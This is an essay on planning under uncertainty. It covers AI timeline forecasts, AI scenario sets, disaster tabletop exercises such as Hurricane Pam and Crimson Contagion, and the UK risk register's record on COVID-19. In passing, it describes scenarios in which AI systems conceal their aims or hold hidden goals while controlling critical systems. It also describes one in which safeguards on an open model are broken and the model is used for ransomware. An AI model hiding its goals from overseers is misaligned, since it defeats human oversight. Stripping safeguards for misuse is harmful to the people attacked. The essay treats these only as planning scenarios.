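In January 2026, newspapers reported that the team had pushed back its forecast dates. eWeek's *How AI Progression May Be Buying Humanity Time* put autonomous AI research in the early 2030s and superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) around 2034. AI risk specialist Malcolm Murray said in the Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* that many people had moved their dates back as they realised how uneven AI performance was.

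AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) soon brought Kokotajlo's median for automated coding forward again, from late 2029 to mid-2028. METR then estimated that Anthropic was improving its AI about twice as fast as it had historically, though it would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times as fast. It guessed that AI caused about 80 per cent of the acceleration. On 10 November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) concluded in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI's contribution to AI research was five months ahead of the scenario.

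Only three months earlier, the team had graded a closely related measure, the speed-up of research software work, as far behind most of the others. Much of the change came from better evidence about what was happening inside one company. A reply to the online post *Scenario planning for AI x-risk* had already argued that outsiders can predict little beyond broad trends in computing power because the details are often trade secrets. Planners outside the companies may therefore get their most important information late and all at once.

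All the forecasters in the November update now expect an AI to surpass human AI researchers in 2027, unless someone deliberately slows development. They also give a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI will at least match top human experts at virtually every cognitive task by the end of that year.

In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) accepts much of METR's evidence but thinks the team has concluded too much from it. METR measured faster AI research but did not show that an excellent AI researcher would soon become excellent at everything else. People who expect slower progress usually dispute that step, arguing that AI companies will still need time to collect data from other fields. The team's model treats the step as one more milestone of AI research. Tadepalli seems right about the evidence, since a measurement at one AI company can't establish how quickly AI will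 learn medicine or construction, but the objection doesn't show that the step will be slow.

In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Patel (2026) interviewed Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil, a researcher who expects slower progress. Kokotajlo put the chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029 at above 50 per cent, and Erdil put it at about 20 per cent. Despite this difference, they agreed that either figure is high enough for governments to need a plan.

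The swings are themselves a problem for planners. The forecast date for AI that can run AI research moved from the early 2030s to 2027 within ten months. If the hospital official had cancelled a four-year project in January and restarted it in November, she would have lost most of a year even though the hospitals' needs had not changed.

### AI 2040

The AI Futures Project published *AI 2040* in July 2026 as a recommendation. In it, the American and Chinese governments act together to delay the arrival of superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* describes a verified agreement, a cautious decade of work on keeping AI under control, and an economy that still changes so fast that only 8 per cent of Americans have paid jobs by the mid-2030s.

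Readers can check very little of this against events unless the two governments sign something like the agreement, but they can still judge whether each step is plausible. The story also gives definite answers to questions that a list of principles would leave out, such as what most adults do when they no longer work. One forum reader doubted that politicians were the real audience, and Semafor reported criticism from people who want faster AI development and reject the idea that superintelligence would inevitably destroy humanity.

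The plan assumes that governments have until about 2030 to prevent superintelligence, but four months after publishing it, the same group thought AI had a roughly even chance of matching top experts across the board by the end of 2027. If AI advances that quickly, negotiators would need to start much sooner, and the technology for verifying an agreement would have to be ready sooner too.

### Why planners use several futures

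Because predicted dates are unreliable, some researchers avoid planning around a single scenario. Katzke (2024), in *Scenario planning for AI x-risk*, argues that people who work on existential risk from AI should test their strategies in several plausible futures. His reasons include that expert surveys are unreliable and that forecasters usually start from how often similar events have happened, but the arrival of transformative AI has no precedent. One analysis of a 2019 forecasting tournament on AI progress found that the site Metaculus only narrowly beat chance.

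Katzke would still use forecasts, but after planners have used scenarios to work out what needs forecasting. A planner can adopt a strategy that works in every future without knowing which one is coming. If the strategy works only in some futures, she needs to estimate how likely those are.

The trouble is the number of possible futures. A planner lists the uncertain features of the world, such as when advanced AI arrives and how hard it is to make safe, and gives each several possible values. BlueDot Impact's notes on Katzke's argument calculate that ten features with five values each produce

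5¹⁰ = 9,765,625

combinations. At one minute each, without a break, a planner would need more than 18 years to consider them all. Katzke puts the practical limit for working through them by hand at four to six features.

Planners can look at each feature separately, as one study of European competition law did with 486 combinations, but they then miss how the features interact. In Katzke's example, someone might prefer advanced AI to arrive in 20 years rather than five, but prefer five if making it safe turned out to be easy.

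They can also group similar futures. Another study used a survey of experts to reduce more than 15 million combinations to four scenarios. Katzke points out that those four are only as reliable as the experts' forecasts. This is a serious problem for his own argument, because he turned to scenarios after finding that experts forecast AI badly. Choosing the few futures that planners will see involves judging what is likely.

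### The Centre for Future Generations' five futures

The Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, limited the number of scenarios by asking yes-or-no questions. Between August 2024 and April 2025, it listed 25 factors that could change major policy decisions and kept the nine that seemed most independent of one another. It left out job losses, for example, because these depend largely on how well AI can work alone.

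Each factor has a checkable definition. Automated AI research means AI agents can make the whole research process at least three times as fast. A multilateral safety agreement must bind at least 20 countries or regions, including the United States, China and the European Union.

Nine yes-or-no factors give 2⁹, or 512, combinations. The team discarded those it considered inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant, and grouped the rest into about ten types. One rule excluded the 128 combinations, a quarter of the total, in which the United States and China escalate their AI rivalry without automated AI research. The rule may be reasonable, but governments could race to build AI weapons or chip factories while people still did most AI research.

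The team also left out futures in which anyone can download very powerful models and no large-scale misuse follows. It excluded this outcome "not because it is unlikely" but because misuse is more relevant to policy. This is a fair way to design a planning exercise, but misuse appears in every future with powerful open models because the team chose them this way, so its presence is not evidence of how likely misuse is.

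The Centre for Future Generations' *The future of AI* presents five futures with two endings each, ranging from a new "AI winter" to an intelligence explosion. The futures differ mainly in whether AI speeds up its own development or progress levels off, and in whether one organisation dominates or many compete. In "Big AI", a few companies sell highly capable agents and gain control over much of daily life. In "Plateau", larger models bring smaller gains and investors lose interest. One ending is a calm period of useful, modest AI. In the other, a research collective breaks the safeguards on a powerful open model by December 2027. Uncensored versions then circulate online, and hackers use them for ransomware attacks on retailers, logistics networks and local governments.

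That last ending is detailed and close to the hospital official's threat, so a scenario set can be as specific as a storyline. The main difference is that readers see ten endings together and cannot easily treat any of them as the expected one.

### The British government's five worlds

The Government Office for Science produced its first set of AI scenarios in 2023 and updated them in 2026. According to Global Government Forum's *UK government sets out five AI scenarios to stress-test policy* (2026), officials chose five uncertainties that were very important and very hard to predict: capability, access, safety, adoption and geopolitics. They drew an axis between two extremes for each uncertainty, then combined positions on these axes into five scenarios.

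| World | AI by 2030 | Some of the difficulties |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | In wide use, but worse than people at key cognitive tasks | Little economic gain |
| 2 | Many countries and companies compete at the frontier | Attackers generally outpace defenders |
| 3 | Can automate most remote work, though people stay involved in most tasks | Countries struggle to check that others follow safety standards |
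| 4 | Automates most remote work from 2029, and companies adopt it rapidly | Many office workers lose their jobs, and most profits go abroad |
| 5 | Outperforms experts at virtually all cognitive tasks from 2029 | An arms race, and AI systems with hidden goals in control of critical systems |

The Office tells departments to ask how they would meet their objectives in each world, what they could measure to see which world is approaching, and where their current plans would fail. It also asks them to consider which world would be best for Britain, how people in other countries would see it, and whether a proposal makes some worlds more likely. In backcasting, planners start from a desirable world in 2030 and work back to the present, listing the steps that would lead there.

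The official could do this in an afternoon. A laboratory that can run on paper is useful in all five worlds. A plan that relies on an American AI company to repair the hospitals' software overnight looks much weaker in World 5, where the United States controls access to the best systems.

World 5 has almost the same plot as *AI 2027*, with a narrow American lead, neglected safety and AI that conceals its aims, but it starts later. The fastest of the five British worlds begins in 2029, while the AI Futures Project now gives a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI will reach that world's level by the end of 2027. If that happens, departments will have tested their plans against five worlds that were all too slow.

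### What each form allows

A storyline's mistakes are easy to find because anyone can look up a test score, a company's revenue or China's industrial policy. The AI Futures Project has used its own errors to revise its forecasts. A set of scenarios can't be graded this way if its writers give no probabilities. In "Plateau", for instance, AI progress has levelled off by late 2026. METR's estimate of Anthropic's progress contradicts this, but the Centre for Future Generations never claimed that "Plateau" was likely, so the failure doesn't count against the set as a whole.

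The definitions in a set of scenarios can still make parts of it testable. Officials could check every six months which of the Centre for Future Generations' nine factors had become true and drop the scenarios that no longer fitted. The Centre has moved in this direction in *The closing window for AI governance*, which recommends combining scenario exercises with specific, quantified projections.

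People are less likely to mistake a set of scenarios for a forecast, because five incompatible scenarios cannot all come true. The AI Futures Project, by contrast, had to explain the title of its single scenario seven months after publication. Such confusion can also affect public trust. When events fall behind a dated storyline, critics can dismiss its warnings along with its dates, even if the events it warns about are only delayed.

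There is little evidence that either form has changed a decision. The clearest case is still the AI Futures Project's own decision to give higher priority to technology for verifying treaties. The Centre for Future Generations also says that Kokotajlo's 2021 story gave it early ideas about which factors to follow, such as the supply of computing power and competition between organisations, so a storyline influenced the design of a scenario set. Millions of people have read *AI 2027*, including the American vice-president, JD Vance, but that does not show that they acted on it. The new British scenarios came out in the summer of 2026, so most departments have had too little time to test a plan against them, change it and fund the change.

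## What planning exercises have shown

In a tabletop exercise, the people who would respond to a crisis work through a scenario together. They take the roles they would hold, hear the events in stages and decide what to do at each stage. In larger "functional" exercises, staff open real operations centres for several days and send one another the requests and reports they would send in an emergency. Afterwards the organisers write an after-action report on what went wrong.

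Planning exercises need a specific scenario because many gaps appear only when one person needs a particular thing from another. If an official asks a dozen hospitals whether they could cope with an IT outage, all may say yes. But if she tells them that their laboratories stopped at six this morning and asks where each will send urgent blood samples, several may name the same private laboratory, which may not have the capacity to serve them all.

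Exercises usually come at the end of a long process. Beriwal (2006), in *Preparing for a Catastrophe*, told the US Senate that planners spend 6 to 18 months writing a general plan for a type of hazard, then 6 to 12 months training people to use it, and then 18 to 24 months testing it against specific events. The full cycle takes two and a half to four and a half years.

### Hurricane Pam

Madhu Beriwal's company had run an exercise to produce a hurricane plan rather than to test an existing one. In September 1998 Hurricane Georges headed for Louisiana but veered away from New Orleans at the last moment. In August 2000 the state asked the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) to fund a plan for a direct hit. FEMA did not respond at the time, and budget problems and disagreements slowed the work that began in 2001, according to *Hurricane Pam*, a chapter of the Senate's 2006 report on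 Hurricane Katrina. When enough money came in 2004, the state had to spend it by the end of September, so the planners had no time to write a plan first and then test it.

From 16 to 23 July 2004, more than 300 officials worked through an imaginary storm called Pam. Hurricane Katrina struck 13 months later. The table uses Beriwal's comparison of the two storms, except for Katrina's death toll, which comes from the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs' *Hurricane Katrina* (2006).

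| | Pam | Katrina |
|---|---|---|
| Rain | 20 inches | 18 inches |
| Flooding in New Orleans | 10 to 20 feet | Up to 20 feet in some areas |
| Levees | Water flowed over them | They broke |
| People in public shelters before landfall | Over 55,000 | About 60,000 |
| Destruction | 233,986 buildings collapsed | 250,000 homes destroyed |
| Hospitals | 15 per cent affected across 13 parishes | All in New Orleans affected |
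| People who left before landfall | 36 per cent | 80 to 90 per cent |
| Deaths | Over 60,000 | Over 1,500 |

Few detailed scenarios turn out to be this accurate. Pam's largest error was its death toll, which was about 40 times too high. Beriwal thinks the exercise helped cause that error, because officials who had seen the death toll pressed harder for people to leave, and New Orleans ordered the first mandatory evacuation in its history. She had an interest in the exercise's reputation, though she also credits accurate weather forecasts and news coverage. Katrina also moved faster than the simulated storm and passed about 15 miles east of the city, so nobody can tell how many lives the exercise saved.

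The scenario also got the cause of the flood wrong. Senator Susan Collins said at the hearing published as the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs' *Preparing for a Catastrophe* (2006) that the state left a levee break out of the scenario after FEMA cut the budget. The error mattered little to the rescue plan, which depended on the depth of the water, but it would have mattered a great deal to an engineer deciding which levees to strengthen.

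Several of Pam's draft plans worked. Rescuers in boats and helicopters first took people to the nearest high ground so that they could go straight back for others, an idea the participants had developed in 2004. Louisiana opened two of the three emergency medical centres they had proposed. During the exercise, participants also discovered that no plan existed for schooling some 250,000 displaced children, and officials began to write one. Planners who have to find classrooms are more likely to notice this gap than those working from an outline that mentions only "mass displacement".

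Transport was the worst failure. A FEMA study found in May 2002 that about 100,000 people in the area had no means of leaving. At a follow-up workshop in July 2005, participants called for 600 buses and 1,200 drivers in place 50 hours before a storm, and judged that transport planning was "less than 10% done". New Orleans had reserved buses but lacked qualified drivers. No level of government arranged the rest, and FEMA received a draft transport plan two days before Katrina arrived. As a result, rescuers left many people on dry ground, where they waited for days without food or water. Participants had also foreseen that floodwater would trap hospital patients, but never worked out how to move them.

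Money was part of the problem. FEMA eventually committed over $1.5 million to the Hurricane Pam exercise, but it postponed a workshop in September 2004 because it could not find $15,000 for travel. Louisiana could have paid that amount itself. FEMA's former head of response, Eric Tolbert, thought the turning point was the Asian tsunami that December, after which FEMA's director became "obsessed with catastrophic events".

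The late start probably did more damage than any error in the scenario. If FEMA had agreed to Louisiana's request in August 2000, Beriwal's usual cycle would have ended between early 2003 and early 2005, before Katrina. Her company got its contract in May 2004, so the same cycle could not have ended before late 2006.

### Crimson Contagion

The US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) ran a four-day pandemic exercise in August 2019, about five months before COVID-19 reached the United States. In it, 19 federal departments and agencies, 12 states and 87 hospitals responded to a fictional new strain of flu that tourists had carried out of China. The exercise began 47 days after the first US case in the scenario, which included forecasts of 110 million illnesses and 586,000 deaths in the United States. Actual US deaths from COVID-19 passed 586,000 in 2021.

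HHS's *Crimson Contagion 2019 Functional Exercise After-Action Report* (2020) describes confusion among federal officials over who was in charge. A 2016 presidential directive allowed HHS to lead the response but gave it no means of assigning work to other departments or paying them for it. Some officials thought HHS led everything, while others thought it led only the medical response and FEMA handled the wider consequences. Both agencies briefed the White House, which caused confusion over whose briefings were official, and they kept their information in different computer systems. States did not know whom to ask for supplies, and they closed schools at different times.

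HHS concluded that it would need more than $10 billion as soon as a dangerous new flu virus appeared. Congress can take more than two months to provide emergency money, and other countries would be buying the same medical supplies in the meantime. The United States could not make enough vaccines, syringes or N95 masks for itself, and HHS expected global production to fall short as well.

Its recommendations included a $10 billion contingency fund, clearer legal authority for HHS, and a White House working group to resolve the contradictory directives. Robert Kadlec, the official responsible, signed the covering letter on 9 December 2019. The American public health agency learned of the outbreak three weeks later, according to the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs (2022). Some states had said they would use the findings to improve their pandemic plans, but the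 Trump administration took little action on many of the lessons, according to HuffPost's summary of a New York Times investigation.

Five months was too short to build mask factories, even for a government that fully believed the scenario, but it was long enough to decide which agency would brief the president and which form states should use to request ventilators. The short lead time therefore largely explains the shortages, but it is a poor excuse for the failures of coordination.

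The exercise was also wrong about one important decision. HHS thought a nationwide emergency declaration under the main disaster-relief law was unlikely, because a governor or tribal leader normally has to request one and the president would probably decide state by state. President Trump declared one in March 2020. Officials can use an exercise to test existing rules, but not to find out how a real president will use them.

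### Whether an accurate scenario is enough

The Pam and Crimson Contagion exercises used detailed, largely accurate scenarios set in the near future, yet the United States was badly prepared for the disasters they described. An accurate scenario was not enough because someone still had to pay for the fixes, and often no one had the authority, the budget or a deadline.

These cases do not show that more distant or vaguer scenarios would have worked better. Planners had discussed a catastrophic hurricane in New Orleans for years before Pam without arranging the buses. The Senate committee found that experts had warned for decades that poor planning would hamper the response to a new disease. Pam at least produced plans that rescuers could use, unlike the earlier warnings about the storm.

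These two exercises are also unrepresentative. Congress investigates disasters, so exercises that preceded a failure leave a long public record, while an exercise that led a city to fix its pumps may leave almost none. To estimate fairly how often exercises help, researchers would have to start with a list of exercises and follow all of them.

### Games about the day after advanced AI arrives

RAND has run the largest published series of AI exercises, on a platform called Infinite Potential. In its "Day After AGI" games, players face an acute crisis just after a major advance towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), or roughly human-level AI. Each scenario also includes a sign that much more powerful AI is on the way. In RAND's original format, players form a committee of the US National Security Council and recommend what the government should do. Girven, one of the researchers, counted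 52 games across nine scenarios and more than 1,400 player hours by October 2025. Each game lasts two hours, so the average was about 13 players per game.

*Infinite Potential—Insights on Economic and Societal Impacts Across Two Scenarios* (Sytsma, 2026) covers 26 games played between April 2025 and May 2026 by people from government, business and civil society. One scenario was an economic crisis, and the other concerned the role of business and civil society. In nearly every game, players warned that AGI could displace whole categories of workers and overwhelm the existing safety nets. Overall, Sytsma finds that the disruption could outpace every tool the government now has. The report mainly recommends building response capabilities, and "playbooks" for using them, before social legitimacy, economic stability and technical control come under threat together.

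This agreement is less impressive than the number of games suggests, because the scenarios assumed the economic disruption. The games are evidence that players could not find adequate tools once the disruption had begun, but not that it will happen, or happen quickly. The finding about tools is still credible, partly because RAND's separate review of AI forecasting, which did not use a game, similarly concluded that support for displaced workers takes years to set up.

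Other games in the series used different threats. *Viral Uplift* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026), on AI and biological danger, collected proposals to monitor the spread of dangerous AI, warn of outbreaks earlier and do more intelligence work. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) found after four games that players wanted resilient systems and a response plan prepared before the crisis. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) found that players' advice depended on how much time they thought they had. Two committees with the same facts could therefore recommend different policies because one expected AGI sooner.

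A European exercise came closer to the official's own problem. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes sessions in Germany, the Netherlands and France, each with 15 to 20 senior officials playing cabinet ministers. In the scenario, criminals were using FlowGPT, a fictional AI model with government backing, for large-scale cyberattacks. The backing is a useful detail because ministers who had promoted the model would have to decide whether to restrict it. Running the same scenario in three countries can also show whether a weakness is specific to one government or shared by all three, but not what a different scenario would have revealed.

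### What players can and cannot discover

Exercises are good at finding missing powers and unclear responsibilities, because these can stop a response even when everyone is calm and competent. If HHS cannot legally assign work to another department in an exercise, it will not be able to do so in a real pandemic either.

Repeating a game helps to find the less obvious gaps. Suppose a plan has a flaw that comes to light in one game out of ten. A single game will probably miss it, but 26 games have a

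1 − 0.9²⁶ ≈ 0.94,

or 94 per cent, chance of revealing it at least once. This assumes that the games are independent and that the scenario gives the flaw a chance to appear. Twenty-six games about job losses might never test whether anyone can legally switch off a data centre.

Games cannot establish how likely the crisis is, because the organisers decide that it happens. Doing well in a game is also weak evidence that the players would do well in a real emergency, because players in a two-hour game are rested, their telephones work, and their families are safe. Planners in New Orleans, by contrast, had expected that responders might be victims themselves.

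The National Academies note that American health agencies have no standard way to conduct or record after-action reviews, and that worries about liability and politics discourage frank ones. If an agency records a gap in writing and someone later dies because of it, the record can be used as evidence against the agency. Organisers may therefore write that "roles lacked clarity" even when the players could have named the person who refused to decide.

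### Which lessons depended on the details

Crimson Contagion allows a rough test, because the real virus differed from the one in the exercise. The scenario included antiviral drugs that worked and a stockpile of flu vaccine that did not match the virus but could serve as a priming dose. States spent time asking how they would receive the vaccine, which was of little use against a coronavirus for which no vaccine stockpile existed. The findings about authority, emergency money and masks applied to the coronavirus almost unchanged.

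HHS could have reached some of those findings without this scenario. It had designed the exercise because its responses to the 2009 flu pandemic, Ebola and Zika had already shown that the country was poorly prepared for emergencies that FEMA does not lead. The exercise made that weakness more precise by identifying which laws conflicted and how much money was missing.

| Lesson | Would other scenarios probably have revealed it? |
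|---|---|
| HHS could not direct other departments | Yes, in any emergency that HHS led |
| The country could not make enough masks | Yes, with most severe respiratory diseases |
| States did not know how they would get stockpiled flu vaccine | Only with a similar strain of flu |
| New Orleans lacked buses and drivers | Yes, in any disaster that emptied the city |
| No plan existed for displaced schoolchildren | Yes, if it forced families out for months |
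| AI-related job losses could overwhelm safety nets | Partly, since a deep recession would strain the same programmes |

Planners would have learned most of the important lessons from any of several different scenarios, provided it was specific enough to make them count buses or find the relevant law. It mattered more that the scenario was detailed than that every detail was correct. Accuracy matters more for remedies designed for one threat, such as a vaccine or a levee, because a wrong detail can make the whole investment useless.

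For the hospital official, this favours two short exercises over one elaborate one. Criminals with an AI agent could shut down the laboratories in the first, and a flood could shut them down in the second. If nobody in either exercise knows who may send patients elsewhere, she should settle that first, whatever she believes about AI. If a problem appears only in the cyberattack, such as restoring software that the attackers may still control, she needs to estimate how likely the attack is before she decides how much to spend on the problem.

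## National risk registers and the test of COVID-19

No government can run an exercise for every possible disaster, so officials first have to decide which ones to plan for. In Britain they record those decisions in the National Security Risk Assessment, which is classified, and publish a shorter version as the National Risk Register. The UK government released the latest register on 14 July 2026. Officials preparing it had to decide how specific to make each scenario and how many years ahead to look. COVID-19 tested the choices made for earlier registers more severely than an exercise could have.

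### From a hazard to a score

If the hospital official wants the register to cover a long failure of laboratory software, the department responsible for the risk must first decide how broadly to describe it. Guidance for the 2016 assessment, which the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024) published, uses terrorism as an example. "Terrorism" covers too many different events for anyone to estimate the harm, while an attack with one type of explosive at one site is too specific to help with general planning. Officials therefore wrote a single entry for an explosive attack on a crowded place, rather than separate ones for shopping centres and streets, because the injuries and debris would be much the same.

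A new entry also had to add something to the list, so a cross-government group asked whether the risk would have different consequences from existing entries, whether it was much more likely than entries with similar consequences, and how it would affect contingency plans. To qualify, an accident or natural hazard needed at least a 1 in 20,000 chance of happening within five years. For a deliberate attack, officials needed credible intelligence that somebody had the intent and capability to carry it out.

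The department then writes the reasonable worst-case scenario in enough detail to estimate the damage. The 2016 guidance gives the example of a flood that affects up to 360,000 properties for up to 14 days. The official's version might be "laboratory systems at up to a dozen hospitals fail for up to ten days". This version keeps the size and duration, which determine how much spare capacity the hospitals need, and drops the season and the AI agent.

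Next, the department scores the scenario's likelihood and impact from 1 to 5. The UK Government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) gives these bands for likelihood:

| Score | Chance within the assessment period |
|---|---|
| 1 | Below 0.2 per cent |
| 2 | 0.2 to 1 per cent |
| 3 | 1 to 5 per cent |
| 4 | 5 to 25 per cent |
| 5 | Above 25 per cent |

Impact is scored from minor (1) to catastrophic (5) and covers seven kinds of harm, including harm to people, essential services, the economy and the environment. The middle bands for likelihood each span a factor of about five, so experts can disagree substantially without changing the score. The lowest band is much wider, so the scores are least precise for the rarest catastrophes. A disaster with a 0.19 per cent chance and one with a 0.005 per cent chance both score 1, although the first is 38 times as likely.

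Outside experts from industry, local bodies, charities and universities then review the work in panels, each with an independent chair, according to the Cabinet Office's *The UK Government Resilience Action Plan* (2026). Under the 2016 rules, a department could reject a panel's advice on a scenario if it gave a clear reason.

The scores influence how specific the preparations are. Guidance for the 2019 assessment, which the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024) also published, reserves specific plans mainly for risks that are likely and severe. For risks with limited or moderate impact, planners prepare for the consequences that many emergencies share, such as power cuts or large numbers of casualties. Officials decide case by case how to prepare for severe but unlikely risks.

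The 2026 register has 95 entries, made up of 87 standalone risks and 8 linked scenarios. The method is good at adding risks that have already occurred somewhere, and many of the changes followed real events. A global IT outage in July 2024 led to an entry for "digital resilience failure", and reported attacks on water companies led to one for a cyberattack on water infrastructure.

### How far ahead officials look

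The forecast horizon has changed several times. *Module 1 report* (Hallett, 2024) presents the first findings of the public COVID-19 inquiry that Hallett chairs. It describes two separate assessments before 2019, one for domestic emergencies and one for wider national security. Infectious diseases generally came under the domestic assessment. Officials merged the two in 2019 and adopted a much shorter horizon.

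| Assessment | Horizon |
|---|---|
| National Risk Assessment, before 2019 | Five years |
| National Security Risk Assessment, before 2019 | 20 years |
| Merged assessment, 2019 | Two years |
| 2026 register, malicious risks | Two years |
| 2026 register, non-malicious risks | Five years |

Some recent documents, such as the Royal Academy of Engineering's *Academy comments on government response to Covid inquiry module*, still describe the register as covering risks that could occur in the next two years. That was true of the 2019 assessment, but the two-year period now applies only to malicious risks, such as terrorism and cyberattacks.

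The merger barely changed the minimum likelihood for including a risk. The old minimum was a 1 in 20,000 chance over five years, or about 1 in 100,000 a year, and the 2019 guidance used 1 in 100,000 a year. But a risk looks smaller when its probability is given over a shorter period. A pandemic with a 3 per cent chance each year has about a 6 per cent chance of occurring within two years, 14 per cent within five and 46 per cent within 20. A minister may well respond differently to 6 per cent than to 46 per cent, even though the annual risk is the same.

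Using two horizons can also give equally likely risks different scores. Suppose criminals have a 2 per cent chance each year of disabling the hospitals' laboratories, and a faulty software update has the same chance. The attack has a 4 per cent chance over two years and scores 3. The faulty update has a chance of nearly 10 per cent over five years and scores 4. The register plots both kinds of risk on one grid, so a reader could easily conclude that accidents are the more likely cause.

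The UK Government says it uses the shorter period because malicious threats can change much more quickly. Forecasting records support this, since predictions that depend on a few people's decisions lose accuracy fast. But a short period hides a rising threat. In the House of Lords' *Preparing for Extreme Risks (RARPC Report) Debate* (2023), the astronomer Lord Rees argued that two-year likelihoods are not enough when dangers such as engineered pandemics and massive cyberattacks are growing every year. He suggested planning perhaps 20 years ahead.

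Suppose an attack has a 1 per cent chance of happening this year, and that chance doubles each year. The chance of at least one attack is 3 per cent over two years and 28 per cent over five, so assessing the risk over five years instead of two raises its score from 3 to 5. AI-assisted attacks may be becoming more likely in this way, and they fall under the two-year rule.

In the House of Lords debate on the committee's report, another member of the committee said that, on risk, "we have rarely been thinking beyond a two-year timeframe". Lord Clement-Jones pressed the minister about a new method that did not seem to go beyond five years.

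Officials could keep the short horizon for estimating likelihood and still take a rough view of later years when a defence has a long lead time. The Royal Academy of Engineering's *Building resilience*, which grew out of a review commissioned by the government in 2021, recommends reassessing each risk on a timetable based on how sensitive it is to technological and social change. Under that approach, officials would reassess AI-assisted cyberattacks more often than river flooding. Frequent reassessment would help them notice a rising threat sooner, but it would not shorten the time needed to prepare a defence.

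### Two scenarios for disease

COVID-19 is the best test of the British method because officials had long expected a pandemic. From 2005 until COVID-19, they ranked pandemic influenza as the most serious civil emergency risk. When Matt Hancock became health secretary in 2018, his officials told him that a pandemic had a 3 per cent chance of occurring each year and that the reasonable worst case was 750,000 deaths.

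The 3 per cent was the chance of any pandemic, so the chance of the worst case, with 750,000 deaths in Britain, must have been lower. Officials based the 3 per cent on three pandemics in the twentieth century, none of which killed nearly that many people there. The 1918 influenza killed about 228,000, in a smaller population, and the 1968 one about 37,500. A reader who saw the figures side by side could easily take 3 per cent as the chance of the worst case. In her 2010 review of the response to swine flu, Dame Deirdre Hine had recorded a similar concern that people might take worst-case scenarios for predictions.

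The assessments also included a scenario for a new infectious disease other than influenza. Hallett's figures show how far apart the two were.

| Year | Deaths from pandemic influenza | Deaths from an emerging infectious disease |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 750,000 | 200 |
| 2016 | 750,000 | 101 to 1,000 |
| 2019 | 820,000 | 200 |

By June 2023 the official British death toll from COVID-19 had passed 225,000, a little over a quarter of the 2019 figure for influenza and more than 1,100 times the figure for an emerging disease. The toll is not fully comparable with the influenza figure, which assumed no countermeasures, because it reflects the effects of lockdowns and vaccines. Even so, the government had a scenario of roughly the right size, but only for influenza.

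The low figure came from SARS, a coronavirus that infected about 8,100 people worldwide in 2002 and 2003. Britain had four cases and no deaths. In 2013 an expert committee told the health department that a new infectious disease of this kind was likely, but that the committee could not estimate the likelihood or impact any further. The department still based its scenario only on SARS. Hallett calls this a significant error, because it implied that a new disease other than influenza would not spread well enough to become a pandemic.

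The department had put the death toll at 200 even though it could not say how bad such an outbreak would be. A scoring system encourages this because every entry needs a number and a blank looks like unfinished work. The 2016 method required an upper and a lower version of each scenario, with the upper one less likely and more damaging, so officials could have used the upper version to describe a coronavirus that spread like influenza. But Hallett found that they made very little use of multiple scenarios for disease.

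The two scenarios also made opposite assumptions about whether a government could stop an outbreak. In the influenza scenario, nothing stopped the virus and half the population fell ill. In the 2019 scenario for an emerging disease, basic contact tracing brought the outbreak under control. Nobody considered a widespread disease that was still worth trying to stop, which would have required contact tracing on a far larger scale.

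Hallett disagrees with the several government departments that told the inquiry COVID-19 was a "black swan", an event so far outside experience that nobody could have foreseen it. SARS had appeared in 2002 and MERS, a deadlier coronavirus, in 2012, and one of her expert witnesses called a coronavirus pandemic a "reasonable bet" before 2020. She accepts that no country could have been fully ready for an unknown disease on this scale, but she criticises officials for not assessing the risk of a new virus reaching pandemic scale when they could have.

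The forecast horizon does not explain this failure. The department's estimate of 3 per cent a year implied a 14 per cent chance over five years, which is high enough for serious preparation, and ministers knew it. Looking 20 years ahead would have raised the figure, but the plan would still have been for the same virus.

### Planning for the deaths

An influenza scenario could still have led to preparations that worked against other viruses, and much of the American exercise Crimson Contagion did. British plans concentrated on coping with illness and death. Hancock told the inquiry that the register assumed many people would fall ill and mentioned no action to prevent it. Chris Whitty, England's chief medical officer, "half" agreed. He believed officials had given too little thought to stopping a pandemic but also needed a practical plan for when everything else failed.

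The omission had practical consequences. Planners who assume that a virus will infect half the country order body bags and arrange cover for absent staff, while stopping the virus requires them to work out how many tests laboratories can run each day and who will telephone the contacts. Hallett found that Britain lacked a system of testing, tracing and isolation that it could expand in a pandemic. Mark Walport, the government's chief scientific adviser at the time, had urged officials in 2013 and twice more in 2014 to use the assessment to prevent risks, and he told the inquiry that he was beginning to sound like a "broken record".

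Officials had not assessed the side effects of a lockdown. In April 2022, a government board noted that lockdown had contributed to a 25 per cent fall in national output between February and April 2020. It also noted that the pandemic assessments still contained no full analysis of such measures. In July 2019, about six months before COVID-19 reached Britain, the government's chief scientific adviser, Patrick Vallance, had warned that the risk assessment method did not capture how one risk can make another worse. The official in charge agreed to look into it.

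Planners also could not see from the national figures who would suffer most. Scotland's assessment mainly replaced the British population figures with Scottish ones, and Wales had no national risk register of its own. Planners defined vulnerability largely by age and medical condition, although poverty and poor housing also affect who falls ill and who can afford to stay at home. This narrow definition was partly due to a lack of detail in the scenarios. A figure such as "50 per cent of the population" did not reveal the problem, but planners might have noticed it if a storyline had followed a care worker with no sick pay through the first fortnight.

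The influenza plans were of some use. Britain had a stockpile of protective equipment, though it contained no gowns. Officials had drafted a Pandemic Influenza Bill, and ministers reused much of it in the emergency law that Parliament passed in March 2020. Scientists had some research studies ready to start in a new outbreak, and Hallett wants a wider range of them. But the government virtually abandoned its 2011 pandemic strategy as soon as it had to use it. The strategy depended on the virus being influenza, whereas the legal powers and equipment were useful against other viruses too.

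### Countries that prepared for the last outbreak

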